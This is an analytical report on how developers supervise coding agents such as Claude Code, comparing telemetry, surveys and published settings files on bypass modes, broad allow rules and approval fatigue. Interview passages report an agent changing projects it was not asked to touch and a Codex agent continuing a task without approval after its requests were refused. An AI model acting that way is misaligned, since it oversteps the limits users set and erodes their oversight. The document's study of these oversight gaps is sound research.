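Comparing the February range of 20% to 40% with the June figure, that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, doesn't show whether growth had stalled, because the figures count different sessions by different people.

The June figure leaves out several kinds of session that the February figure may include. The total share of sessions without manual approval in June was 50% if half of those sessions began in bypass mode, or 30% if five-sixths did.

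There is no overall figure for February to compare with that total. The curve gives a share for each level of experience, so the average depends on how many sessions came from users at each level. If 10% of sessions came from users at the 40% end and the rest from users at the 20% end, the average was 22%. If half came from each end, it was 30%. The June total of 50% would be a steep rise from either average, while the June total of 30% might be no rise.

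The groups of users also differ. The February curve leaves out everyone who signed up before September 19, 2025, while Anthropic mentions no such limit for June. Earlier customers had more time to change their settings and may have been keener on new tools.

A later point in the February series would help. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, which Anthropic published in June using sessions up to April, could have provided one. The paper describes its new measures as complementing the earlier ones, including how often people approve actions automatically, but it reports no new figure for automatic approval.

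### How newcomers change the total

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Growth that fast can lower the overall share of users who override the default approval settings, even while every group of users loosens its settings.

The overall share of auto-approved sessions can fall even when both new and experienced users auto-approve more of their sessions, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In an invented example, new users auto-approve 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%. Experienced users account for 30% of all sessions, so the overall share is 26% (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40). A wave of sign-ups then cuts experienced users' part of all sessions to 15%, while the auto-approved share rises to 21% among new users and 44% among experienced users. The overall share falls to about 24.5% (0.85 × 21 + 0.15 × 44).

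The effect reverses when growth slows. If sign-ups nearly stop and the newcomers gain experience until experienced users again account for 30% of sessions, the overall rate rises to about 28%, although neither group's rate has changed since the wave. If a company published only the overall rate, its users would seem to have suddenly become less cautious.

The same arithmetic applies to the growth rate for allow rules. Suppose that a tenth of June's active users had joined in the previous five weeks, that a fifth of those newcomers already had a rule, and that nobody had left. For the total to rise from 44.5% to 49.5%, the share among the other nine-tenths must have risen from 44.5% to about 53%, and the newcomers would have hidden part of that rise. Departures could have the opposite effect, since people who barely used the program, and so never wrote a rule, are probably the most likely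 to drop out of the count of active users.

### Longer turns as an indirect sign

Few direct figures exist, and the length of time an agent works without a person is only an indirect measure. Anthropic tracks this as turn duration, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

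Someone who has to approve every command is unlikely to let an agent work for 45 minutes, so looser settings probably contributed to the increase. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps, and suggests that experienced users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all played a part.

Turn duration is still a poor measure of approval settings. Turns can get shorter even as people supervise less, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner, as does an agent that splits the work among several others. Harder tasks make turns longer even if the user's settings stay the same. Anthropic acknowledges these problems and says it can measure only their net result. The one-in-a-thousand turn is also not evidence about ordinary users, whose turns hardly changed.

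From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be because the user base doubled and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Either change could shorten turns without anyone tightening their approval settings.

Two other groups have since measured turns in Claude Code, with different definitions and very different users:

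| Source | Users and period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive use, to early 2026 | about 45 seconds | over 45 minutes at the January peak |
| jellyfishresearch | Companies' telemetry, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers who share their logs, to September 2026 | about 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The 94-minute figure comes from jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which combines Claude Code telemetry with data on the code that companies produced. It includes idle time. In one of the long runs, the agent had spent more than three hours waiting for an automated build and test process, and another agent was checking something every ten minutes. The method also adds one minute to every turn, so the median of one minute is the lowest value possible, and the true median could be a few seconds.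 Unlike Anthropic, jellyfishresearch found a jump with a new model. The longest turns went above 150 minutes soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.7, then settled near 90.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. The median turn in these sessions was less than half as long as Anthropic's, but the longest turns were longer. Developers who volunteer such logs are early adopters working on public projects, so the table's rows, read from top to bottom, don't show growth over time.

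Within their own data, though, Baumann and colleagues found a clear rise in vibe coding, their term for sessions in which the agent writes more than 99% of the code that the user saves to the project. Such sessions went from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months. This fits with people delegating more, but a user can let an agent write all the code and still approve every edit and command. The dataset was also growing quickly throughout, so new users may account for part of the change.

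Among a more stable group, Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This drop of almost 40% is the closest thing to evidence that a given group of people became more hands-off over calendar time. But these employees work at the company that makes the product, and Anthropic counted interventions of every kind, so the share who had turned off approval prompts could have changed by much more or much less.

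Future increases in running time will be even harder to interpret, because a change of default can now lengthen an agent's runs for people who never changed a setting. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default.

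## What do developers say in surveys about how they approve agent actions?

Telemetry can show that a user accepted a prompt, but not whether they read it first or why they allowed every Python command. Several groups asked developers about this in 2026. University researchers ran the two most detailed studies, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ran a larger but shorter poll.

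### Requiring approval and reading the request

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed coding agent users in August and September 2026. They first advertised through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, then used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to reach more developers outside North America. Participants could receive $6 for a valid response.

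The team received 583 submissions and kept 203:

- It removed 122 for incomplete answers, failed attention checks, duplicates and similar faults. Five of these had identified themselves as bots.
- It removed 251 because the respondent finished in under 13 minutes. Pilot participants had needed a median of 24.
- It removed seven more after checking suspicious answers by hand.

All 251 responses removed for being too fast came through social media, where they made up two-thirds of the responses remaining at that stage. The reward may have attracted people who had never used an agent, so strict screening made sense. But people who rush through a questionnaire may also rush through approval prompts, so the screening could have left a group that is more careful than most users. The main results pointed in the same direction among the Prolific participants, none of whom were removed for answering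 too fast.

Wu and colleagues sought a range of practices, not a representative sample. About 64% of respondents lived in the United States, 79% used Claude Code, and the median respondent had used agents for 12 months. Respondents also seem more willing than most to change settings, since only 27% usually kept their tool's default model.

The most common safeguard, reported by 63% of the 203 respondents, was requiring approval or warnings before risky actions. Yet 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The two shares add up to 127%, so at least 27% of respondents reported both.

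The 64% counts anyone who is lax about at least one type of action, so it is higher than the share for any single type. Those shares ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services. The 64% includes developers who approve web searches with little review but check every deletion carefully, which is arguably fine.

Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully didn't reliably review the agents' actions as carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference isn't statistically significant, but each group had only about 100 people, so the study could easily have missed a real one. If the true figure for the others is 67%, the confidence interval allows anything from about 45% to 74% for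 the careful reviewers. Even at 45%, many of them would be checking some actions less closely than code.

Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were an exception. They were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action without looking, such as destructive commands and changes to production systems.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Their odds of doing so were still 2.8 times as high after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Wu and colleagues suggest that these developers may watch the agent work instead of studying each request, since 57% of all respondents said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. People who have heard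 about incidents might also be more honest about their habits.

### Autonomy depends more on the person than the task

The same respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. In a statistical model by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The other 70.3% includes measurement error and any variation in how the same person treats different activities.

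Who the developer is therefore predicts a rating much better than whether the agent is writing tests (which 53% rated 4 or 5) or planning (34%). Developers may differ partly because they use the scale differently, since one person's 4 can be another's 3. But we would also expect stable personal habits because of how the products work. As Wu and colleagues point out, many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, so a user who picks a mode carries it from one kind of task to the next.

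Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

### What makes people grant or refuse a permission

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked about the reasons for these decisions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the interviews to write a survey, which 115 people completed. They recruited respondents through professional contacts, Reddit and social networks, and just over half worked in Sweden or Brazil.

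Respondents first had to say whether they had noticed agents asking for permission. The eight who said no skipped the questions on permissions, which left 107 respondents. Those eight may include people who always work in bypass mode and never see a prompt, so the results could be missing some of the users with the loosest settings.

| Response | Permission or circumstance | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|---|
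| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98% |
| | A controlled or isolated environment | 82% |
| | Clearly limited access | 81% |
| | Trust in the tool or its maker | 57% |
| | Safeguards against risky actions | 55% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69% |
| | A request that doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 62% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 59% |
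| | Administrator (root) access | 56% |
| | Deletion | 23% |

Nearly all developers surveyed are comfortable with read-only access, and most would never let an agent see sensitive data. In practice, it is hard to allow one without the other. Even Claude Code's Manual mode lets the agent read files in the working folder without asking. That folder may well contain a file of passwords, so a developer who would refuse to share them may never be asked.

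Interviewees also cared about whether an action matched what they had asked for. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and told it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several of Codex's requests, and the agent then continued the task without asking for approval. He couldn't tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits he had set.

### Habit, fatigue and blanket approval

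In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. Some said they looked mainly at the file named in the request (32%) or at its command or title (25%). The shares add up to 160%, so many respondents must have chosen more than one answer, perhaps because they read some requests and skim others.

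22% of respondents refused to give blanket permission through saved approvals and preferred to be asked each time. The other 78% don't necessarily grant it, because some may not have ticked that option.

Thirty-four percent of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher, because respondents were judging themselves. The interviews suggest some reasons. One practitioner found it exhausting to read and approve each request. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. A third stopped caring once the requests looked familiar, and a fourth read nothing when he had only three hours to deliver.

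For this reason, Salerno and colleagues argue that toolmakers shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. The same caution applies to telemetry. When a user clicks "don't ask again" for `npm test`, the vendor records a decision to allow the command, but the user may only have wanted to stop the prompts.

### Stack Overflow's autopilot figure

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports on a late April 2026 poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals. In the poll, 59% said they use AI agents in their work, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey. Stack Overflow also reports that 63% "rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot" and that 60% block agents from making system changes without approval. It concludes that agents remain mostly monitored at work.

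It isn't clear whether the 63% who never let an agent run on autopilot are a share of all 1,100 respondents or only of those who use agents. If the figure covers all respondents, it includes the 41% who don't use agents at work. Only the other 22 points would then come from agent users, meaning about 37% of them never use autopilot. Stack Overflow more likely means a share of agent users, because the same passage uses the phrase "agentic users". In that case, 37% of agent users let an agent run on autopilot at least occasionally.

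The phrase "entirely on autopilot" is also narrow. Programmers who have turned off every prompt could truthfully answer "never" if they watch the agent work, or if they leave it running and review the changes afterwards.

One of the poll's questions was "For your current workflows, do you coordinate/monitor multi-agent activities?", but the answers sort people by how many agents they use, not by how closely they monitor them. Of the respondents, 69% used a single agent, and 54% of the single-agent users worked with it every day.

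*The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), a survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners, found that most respondents still require a "human in the loop". This phrase is also ambiguous, since it could mean a person who approves each action or one who sees only the result. The table shows how three invented users might answer the survey items, and what a vendor's records would show about them.

| User | Requires approval before risky actions? | Rarely or never uses autopilot? | Vendor's records |
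|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in Manual mode with a rule for every Python command | Probably yes | Yes | An interpreter rule |
| Works in bypass mode, watches the screen and interrupts | Probably no | Probably yes | A session that started in bypass mode |
| Has never touched a setting, so runs in auto mode | Could say either | Could say either | The default |

### Who answers, and what they remember

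People who answer surveys about coding agents tend to be interested in them. Salerno and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent users with strong experiences or opinions about permissions. Our World in Data cautions that Stack Overflow's annual survey may not represent developers worldwide because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see it. Sample size is a smaller problem, but even a random sample of 107 people would leave a margin of error of about nine points on either side of the 48% who say they read requests carefully.

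Developers can recall their approval habits more easily than their saved settings. Wu and colleagues asked respondents to think about the past month or their most recent typical month of work, which helps them estimate how often they do something. It helps less with recalling a rule they saved months earlier, because the rule stops the prompts that would remind them of it. The team didn't ask about allowlists, so it can't tell respondents who click "yes" without reading from those who have set the agent not to ask.

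The results are also harder to interpret because Anthropic began making automated review the default in August, while the survey was running, and most respondents used Claude Code. Some may have been describing a month in which the default changed.

Respondents may also want to look careful. Both academic surveys were anonymous, which should reduce this. But almost half of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described their understanding of agent behaviour as partial or absent, whereas 73% of survey respondents claimed full understanding. The researchers warn against comparing the two groups directly because they were different people, but some of the gap may arise because ticking a box marked "full" is easier than explaining to an interviewer how the agent works.

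In the survey, 70% of the 107 respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read permission requests carefully. The two items describe nearly the same behaviour.

If developers exaggerate their care, the figures for requiring approval (63%) and blocking unapproved changes (60%) are probably too high, and the figure for approving without close review (64%) is probably too low. Enthusiasts could bias the figures in the opposite direction, because some take pride in how much they delegate. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) opens with the familiar boast that an agent writes all of someone's code. About 22% of the more than 15,000 professional developers JetBrains surveyed said agents wrote over 80% of theirs. JetBrains weights its results by region, employment and other characteristics, so its sample is far better than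 the others. But the survey asked who writes the code, and a developer can let an agent write all of it while approving every command.

### Where surveys and telemetry agree

In surveys, 64% of one sample said they often approved some actions without close review, and a third of another admitted to skimming. These answers help to explain why Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt (93% according to Salerno and colleagues, and 97% according to Anthropic's August post). They also make it unlikely that the high rates are entirely due to agents proposing sensible commands and users checking them.

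The survey answers also support the idea that individual users supervise agents less over time. In Anthropic's February data, experienced users auto-approved more sessions, but this may partly reflect which users stayed. Salerno and colleagues asked people how they themselves had changed, so others dropping out can't explain the 34% who said they had become less careful. But one interviewee had grown more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, and a minority of the code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* became less likely to approve.

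The surveys fit well with Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 57% said they watched the agent and intervened when needed, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' said they interrupted, redirected or stopped it. When Wu and colleagues asked why people stepped in, the most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to watch agents mainly to keep them on track, so watching is a doubtful substitute for reading the prompts that guard against harmful commands.

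### Where they conflict

The hardest figures to reconcile are the 63% of respondents who say they require approval before risky actions and the 24% to 48% of active command-line users who, by Anthropic's count, had rules in June that let an agent run practically any code. Both could be true arithmetically. Even at 48%, only 11% of users would have to be in both groups, if the figures described the same people.

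The overlap is probably larger, and the developers in it aren't necessarily lying. A developer who has allowed every Python command still sees some prompts, and so may not realise how much that rule allows. Settings files are therefore better evidence of what an agent can do without asking than developers' own accounts.

Stated refusals have the same weakness. More than half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would never grant an agent administrator access, but in bypass mode an agent acts without approval prompts. The survey doesn't link respondents' answers to their settings, so it can't show how many use settings that contradict their answers.

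Stack Overflow found that 63% of respondents rarely or never used autopilot in April, while a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode in June. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of sessions. If the other 37% of respondents included most of the heavy users, they could easily account for a quarter of all sessions.

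### The question that's missing

None of these surveys appears to include a question about which permission mode people use. Several come close:

- Burk (2026), in *State of Agentic Coders (Q1 2026)*, asked developers to rate their agents' autonomy from 0 ("I approve every step manually") to 5 (agents run for hours or days while the user is away). The scale begins with approval and ends with running time, so a person who uses bypass mode for ten-minute tasks has no obvious place on it. Burk collected 199 valid responses, fewer than he had hoped for.
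- *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a user study with 16 participants. Its screening form asked how often they chose "Always Allow" simply to stop a prompt from appearing. That is a good question about saved approvals, but 16 people can't show how common the habit is.
- DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025), from Google's research programme on software delivery, includes an item on how often people use "agent mode", in which the AI works in the background and may make changes "without direct oversight". The word "may" lets in both users who approve each command and users who approve none.

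Asking for the name of a mode wouldn't work well either. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the program's command line lists six modes and also accepts the outdated name `default`. Before version 2.1.283, the starting mode also depended on the user's subscription plan. A better question would describe what the agent does:

*Think of your most recent session with a coding agent. Suppose the agent had wanted to run a command that no saved rule covered. What would have happened? Please check your tool's settings before you answer.*

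| Answer | Main settings it covers |
|---|---|
| The agent would have waited for me to approve the command | Manual and accept-edits in Claude Code; Allowlist in Cursor; Default Approvals in Copilot |
| The command would have run in a sandbox, and the agent would have asked me only to go beyond it | Ask for approval in Codex; Manual with the sandbox on in Claude Code |
| A second AI model would have decided, at least for riskier commands | auto in Claude Code; Auto-review in Codex and Cursor |
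| The command would have run without anyone's approval, inside a sandbox or container | Codex with prompts off and the sandbox on; bypass mode in a container |
| The command would have run without anyone's approval and without such a limit | Bypass mode on an ordinary computer |
| I don't know | |

The question is about commands because Cursor, for example, edits files without prompting for approval. It covers the most recent session because people asked what they "usually" do may describe their intentions, and because the answers then show what share of developers use a setting now, not what share have ever used it.

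Surveys would fill most of the gaps in the published figures if they also asked who chose the approval setting (the respondent, the product, the project's authors or an employer), whether any saved rule allows all Python, Node or shell commands, and how many sessions respondents run in a week. Researchers could use the session counts to estimate a share of sessions to compare with Anthropic's 25%.

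Some people would still answer from memory, but a vendor could measure how much this affects the results by showing the question to a random sample of consenting users inside the product and comparing each answer with the mode in its records. The share of users who choose "I don't know" or name the wrong behaviour would also show how many people rely on a setting they don't know they have.

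## What do published settings files show, and how far do tutorials and templates shape them?

Some developers publish their coding agents' settings files, often by accident. Unlike survey answers, these files don't rely on memory, and people outside the company that makes the agent can read them. The largest study appears to be by UpGuard (2026), a company that sells security services. It collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories and reported in January that about one in seven let the agent run any Python program without asking.

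### How a private file becomes public

Claude Code combines settings from several places, which the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* ranks from highest priority to lowest: an employer's managed settings, options typed on the command line, a project's local file, the project's shared file and the user's personal file. A team commits the shared file to its repository on purpose. The local file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, holds one developer's settings for one project, and Claude Code saves a rule there when the developer clicks "don't ask again".

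Developers usually tell Git, a version control program, to leave the local file out of the repository. UpGuard presumes the developers in its sample skipped this step because the file held no passwords.

The AI security company Lakera looked for Claude Code's local settings file on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Developers build npm packages from their project folders, and npm doesn't exclude the `.claude` folder by default. Lakera checked about 46,500 new or updated packages and found the file in 428 of them (0.9%). Of those files, 33 contained credentials, including tokens for publishing to npm. The credentials were there because developers had permanently approved commands containing a password or token, and Claude Code had saved the commands word for word.

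The 0.9% doesn't measure how many people loosen their settings, because many package authors don't use Claude Code and others leave the folder out of their packages. Lakera reports which secrets leaked but not how many settings files let the agent run Python or delete files, so its scan can't confirm UpGuard's percentages.

### What UpGuard counted

UpGuard read each rule in the files and counted the share of files that allowed a whole family of commands:

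| Command family | Share of files | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download from any web address, or send data to it |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Publish changes to a remote repository |
| Python | 14.5% | Run any Python program |
| Node | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
| `sed` | 8.2% | Edit text, and in some forms run other commands |
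| `awk` | 5.1% | Process text, and in some forms run other commands |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Start a new shell and run anything in it |

UpGuard doesn't report how many files had more than one of these rules. The share with at least one of the Python, Node and `bash` rules is therefore between 14.5%, if the rules overlap as much as possible, and 31.5%, if no file had more than one. UpGuard also gives no figure for the loosest rule, which allows every shell command. The `bash` rule has the same effect, but less obviously.

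The `find` figure is the largest in the table and probably the least worrying. UpGuard treats the rule as dangerous because `find` has an option that runs another command on every file it locates. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, made the same assumption when they scanned repositories for Red Hat. They withdrew 62 findings after learning from Claude Code's documentation that a wildcard rule for `find` doesn't approve the options that run commands or delete files. The separate script they had written to check the scanner missed the mistake because it made the same one. Kapner and colleagues consulted the documentation in September, and Claude Code may have worked differently when UpGuard collected its files.

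The 22.2% of UpGuard's files that allowed `rm` without asking are harder to explain, because 69% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said that a request to delete files made them less likely to agree. Some of those developers may only have wanted to stop being asked about temporary files, but the rule they saved also covers the rest of the disk. Claude Code still stops before deleting a critical folder.

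UpGuard also found that only 1.1% of files contained a deny rule, which blocks a command outright. The share of users with such a rule may be higher. The approval prompt lets a user save an approval but not a refusal, so a local file that grows by clicking will contain only allow rules. People who write deny rules by hand may well put them in their personal file, to cover every project, or in the team's shared file, and UpGuard collected neither.

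### Who is in the sample

UpGuard writes that "4,101 users" allowed `rm`, but 4,101 is the number of files. A developer with ten public projects could have contributed ten of them. UpGuard calls its files "unique", which may mean it removed identical copies. If so, a hundred people who pasted in the same template would count once.

The sample mainly covers people who kept some prompts and removed others. It leaves out people who always work in bypass mode, because they never see a prompt, have no reason to save a rule and may have no local file at all. It also leaves out people who answer every prompt with a plain "yes", which saves no rule.

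A published file also keeps the settings from the developer's last commit. If the developer abandoned the project in August 2025, UpGuard would have counted that month's settings. If they later deleted the Python rule on their own computer, the public copy would still contain it.

It's hard to say whether people who publish a private file are more or less careful than others. Committing a hidden folder by mistake suggests some carelessness, and professional teams probably catch it more often than people working alone. But someone working alone on a hobby project has less to lose from a bad command, so a loose rule may be a reasonable choice. UpGuard doesn't report how many of the projects were active or had more than one contributor, which would help answer the question.

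Many projects that use agents publish no settings file. Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, searched 36,710 established open-source projects and found Claude Code configuration in 2,525. Only 415 of those (16.4%) contained a settings file. Other projects use agents without leaving any file. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, found files from coding agents in 12% of 128,018 GitHub projects, but estimated from commits and other traces that 22% to 29% had used an agent.

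Kapner and colleagues found broad rules less often than UpGuard did. They examined 2,660 repositories that contained at least two kinds of agent configuration. In 67 of them, the settings allowed every shell command or a whole family of commands that can run other code, such as Python, a package runner or `awk`. Those 67 were 2.5% of the full sample and 12.6% of the 533 repositories with settings or hooks (scripts that run at fixed points in a session). The 12.6% is below UpGuard's 14.5% for Python alone, even though it covers a much wider range of commands.

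Some of the 533 had hooks but no list of allowed commands, so the share among repositories with such a list is higher than 12.6%. Kapner and colleagues also found many of their repositories through GitHub topics, curated lists and plugin marketplaces. The owners of those repositories expect other people to read their configuration and may have tidied it first. People may well be stricter in files they mean to share, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show it.

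### Why Anthropic's figure is higher

Anthropic's figures for June imply that 24% to 48% of active command-line users had a rule letting the agent run practically any code, compared with 14.5% to 31.5% of UpGuard's files. Several differences between the counts could explain the gap.

Anthropic counted users, while UpGuard counted files. If 20% of project files contain an interpreter rule, each user has three projects, and rules occur independently across projects, then 49% of users have such a rule in at least one project (1 − 0.8³). If the same people add the rule to every project they work on, the share of users stays at 20%. Real users must fall between these cases. Anthropic may also have counted rules in personal files. A Python rule there covers every project, so a user who has one has no reason to repeat it in a local file.

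The counts were also taken about five months apart, and in June the share of users with allow rules was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Growth at that rate since January could alone explain the gap, but no published figure shows whether the share grew that fast.

The choice of denominator has the opposite effect. UpGuard's percentages are shares of projects that have a local settings file, which usually exists because somebody saved something in it. Anthropic's 49.5% figure implies that about half of its users had no manually created rule, and including them lowers any share of all users.

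This last difference helps with the ambiguity in Anthropic's wording, which could mean that either 97% or 48% of users with a rule had a very broad one. UpGuard's files mostly come from people who had saved a rule, so they can serve as a rough check. If 31.5% of projects have a broad rule, the highest share consistent with the files, and each project is again treated as independent, then 53% of users with two projects would have a broad rule somewhere. Reaching 97% would take nine projects per user. Growth since January, rules in personal files and programs that UpGuard didn't list would all reduce the number of projects needed. Even so, 48% is much easier to reach, which favors the lower estimate of about 24% of all active users.

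### Rules that the product proposes

A settings file doesn't show whether the user typed a rule allowing every Python command, pasted it or clicked a button to add it. According to UpGuard, Claude Code suggests rules when a user keeps approving similar actions, and a suggestion can allow `curl` to access any web address or Python to run any script. Lakera instead describes a button that saves the exact command. Both descriptions may be right for different commands or versions. If UpGuard's is right for Python, many of the 14.5% may not have thought of the rule until Claude Code suggested it.

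Products differ in how broad a rule they offer when a user chooses "always allow". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes OpenCode's dictionary of about 130 commands, written by a language model, which sets how many words of a command the rule keeps. For `git` it keeps two, so a user who always allows a commit gets a rule for `git commit` with any options. If the user has set OpenCode to ask about shell commands, it must still ask before `git push`. A product that kept one word would allow every Git command. Two users who made the same choice would then have very different rules, so a count of broad rules would depend on how products shorten commands as much as on what users chose.

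Some rules contain clues to their origin. UpGuard found 8,341 instances of rules that contained a username, usually within a file path. A tutorial wouldn't include the reader's own username, so these rules probably come from clicks or were written on the user's own machine. They would appear in at most 45% of files, even if every instance came from a different file. Lakera's 33 files with credentials must also contain rules saved during real work. The Python rule has no such clue and is so general that it could have come from any source.

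### Rules that people copy

UpGuard concludes that developers have been "copying overly broad permissions" or building up loose permission lists to avoid approval prompts. The study gives no evidence of copying, and if UpGuard removed identical files, it discarded the best evidence of it.

Developers can copy settings from public repositories and published papers. Some developers keep their personal configuration in public "dotfiles" repositories, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a guide for researchers who study agents through public code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) print the same settings template, including the same explanatory text, so either one paper took it from the other or both took it from a common source.

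In a broader study, *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) searched 10,008 GitHub repositories for identical configuration files. After allowing for forks (copies of an entire repository), 10.1% of the files were exact duplicates of a file in another repository. In three-quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organizations.

Madatha presents this as a finding about agent configuration, but only 6,145 of the 30,581 files configured an agent. The other 24,436 were workflows that build and test code automatically. The 3,075 duplicates could include anywhere from none to half of the agent files. Madatha also found explicit permissions in just 31 agent files, using a parser he describes as fragile, so the study provides almost no evidence of how often people copy approval rules.

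### Skills that carry their own approvals

The evidence on copying is better for skills than for settings. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Its author can list tools that the agent may use without asking for approval while it follows the skill. Someone who installs a skill to format reports may therefore also be approving shell commands.

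*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) matched 3,709 skills in ordinary GitHub projects to originals in a public registry. About 70% of the copies were almost identical to the original. Of the 2,462 copies that dealt with software engineering, 53% never changed after the project adopted them, and in 40% of those cases the author had since updated the original. If an author later removes a risky approval from a skill, many existing copies will probably keep it.

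People who adapt a skill don't often change its permissions. Gao and colleagues examined 188 copies that adopters had altered, and 24 (12.8%) changed the environment setup or permissions. Both kinds of change are in one category, so at most 12.8% of the copies changed permissions.

Most skills don't list any approvals, however. Gao and colleagues found a list in about 15% of registry skills and 12% of project skills. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, found that 770 of 6,061 skills from two marketplaces (12.7%) had one. The lists also aren't necessarily broad. Kapner and colleagues found a broad approval in 5.1% of repositories with skills.

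In Claude Code, according to Kapner and colleagues, an approval from a skill expires when the user sends the next message, and any deny rules still apply. The approval adds nothing to the user's settings file, so UpGuard's method would miss it, and Anthropic's count of manually created rules presumably does too. Some users with no allow rules therefore run commands without a prompt whenever they use a particular skill, and they may not know why.

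### Rules that a team shares

A shared settings file can change the rules for everyone who works on a project. Anthropic explains in its example settings that deny rules and rules that require a prompt apply immediately, while allow rules apply only after each developer accepts a dialog. A team can therefore tighten its members' settings without their agreement, but not loosen them. Claude Code also checks deny rules before allow rules, so developers can't cancel a team's deny rule by adding an allow rule of their own.

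That dialog may not stop many people. A developer who has just joined a project and wants to start work has little reason to refuse, and may not know what a rule covering every Python command permits. Anthropic doesn't say whether its count of users with interpreter rules includes people who got them this way.

No study appears to have counted how many shared files set bypass mode as the starting mode. For Claude Code, the count would show only what a project's authors had wanted, because the program ignores that setting in a shared file. Researchers could make a first count for several tools using the dataset from Galster and colleagues, which contains the full text of 472 settings files. The count wouldn't cover GitHub Copilot, because its users configure project settings on GitHub's website. Researchers would also need to separate shared files from local ones. An earlier study by Galster,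 Abubakar and colleagues (2026), *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched for both kinds of Claude Code file together.

### What guides and templates recommend

Anyone looking for advice on approval prompts can easily find guides that recommend removing them. The four examples in the table all attach conditions or limits:

| Source | What runs without a prompt | Conditions and limits |
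|---|---|---|
| Docker's guide to YOLO mode | Everything | An isolated, disposable environment; limited network access; temporary credentials; a copy of the project |
| Anthropic's example for one developer | One read-only command and one file read | Everything else keeps its default |
| Anthropic's example for an organization | Only what the administrator allows | No bypass mode; a sandbox; a block on `curl` |
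| The template in the two social science papers | Every shell command and file edit | A sandbox; no web access; no access to SSH keys or cloud credentials |

Docker argues that the danger of bypass mode depends on where the agent runs, because a developer can discard a disposable environment if it is damaged. It recommends that company administrators set up the isolation for everyone, so that individual developers don't decide when to skip prompts. Docker sells the sandboxes and the administrative tools, but researchers without a product to sell chose a similar arrangement for their template.

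Anthropic tells readers to copy the parts they want from its examples but warns that none of them "is a recommended baseline". The warning is sensible, because the examples exist to show how the settings work. Readers may well skip it, since a complete file from the product's maker looks like a recommendation.

Copying only part of a template can remove its protection. The social science template allows every shell command and blocks `curl`, but a Python program can download a web page without it. The sandbox makes this combination reasonably safe. A reader who copies the allow rules without the sandbox gets an agent that can do almost anything, even with the `curl` block in place.

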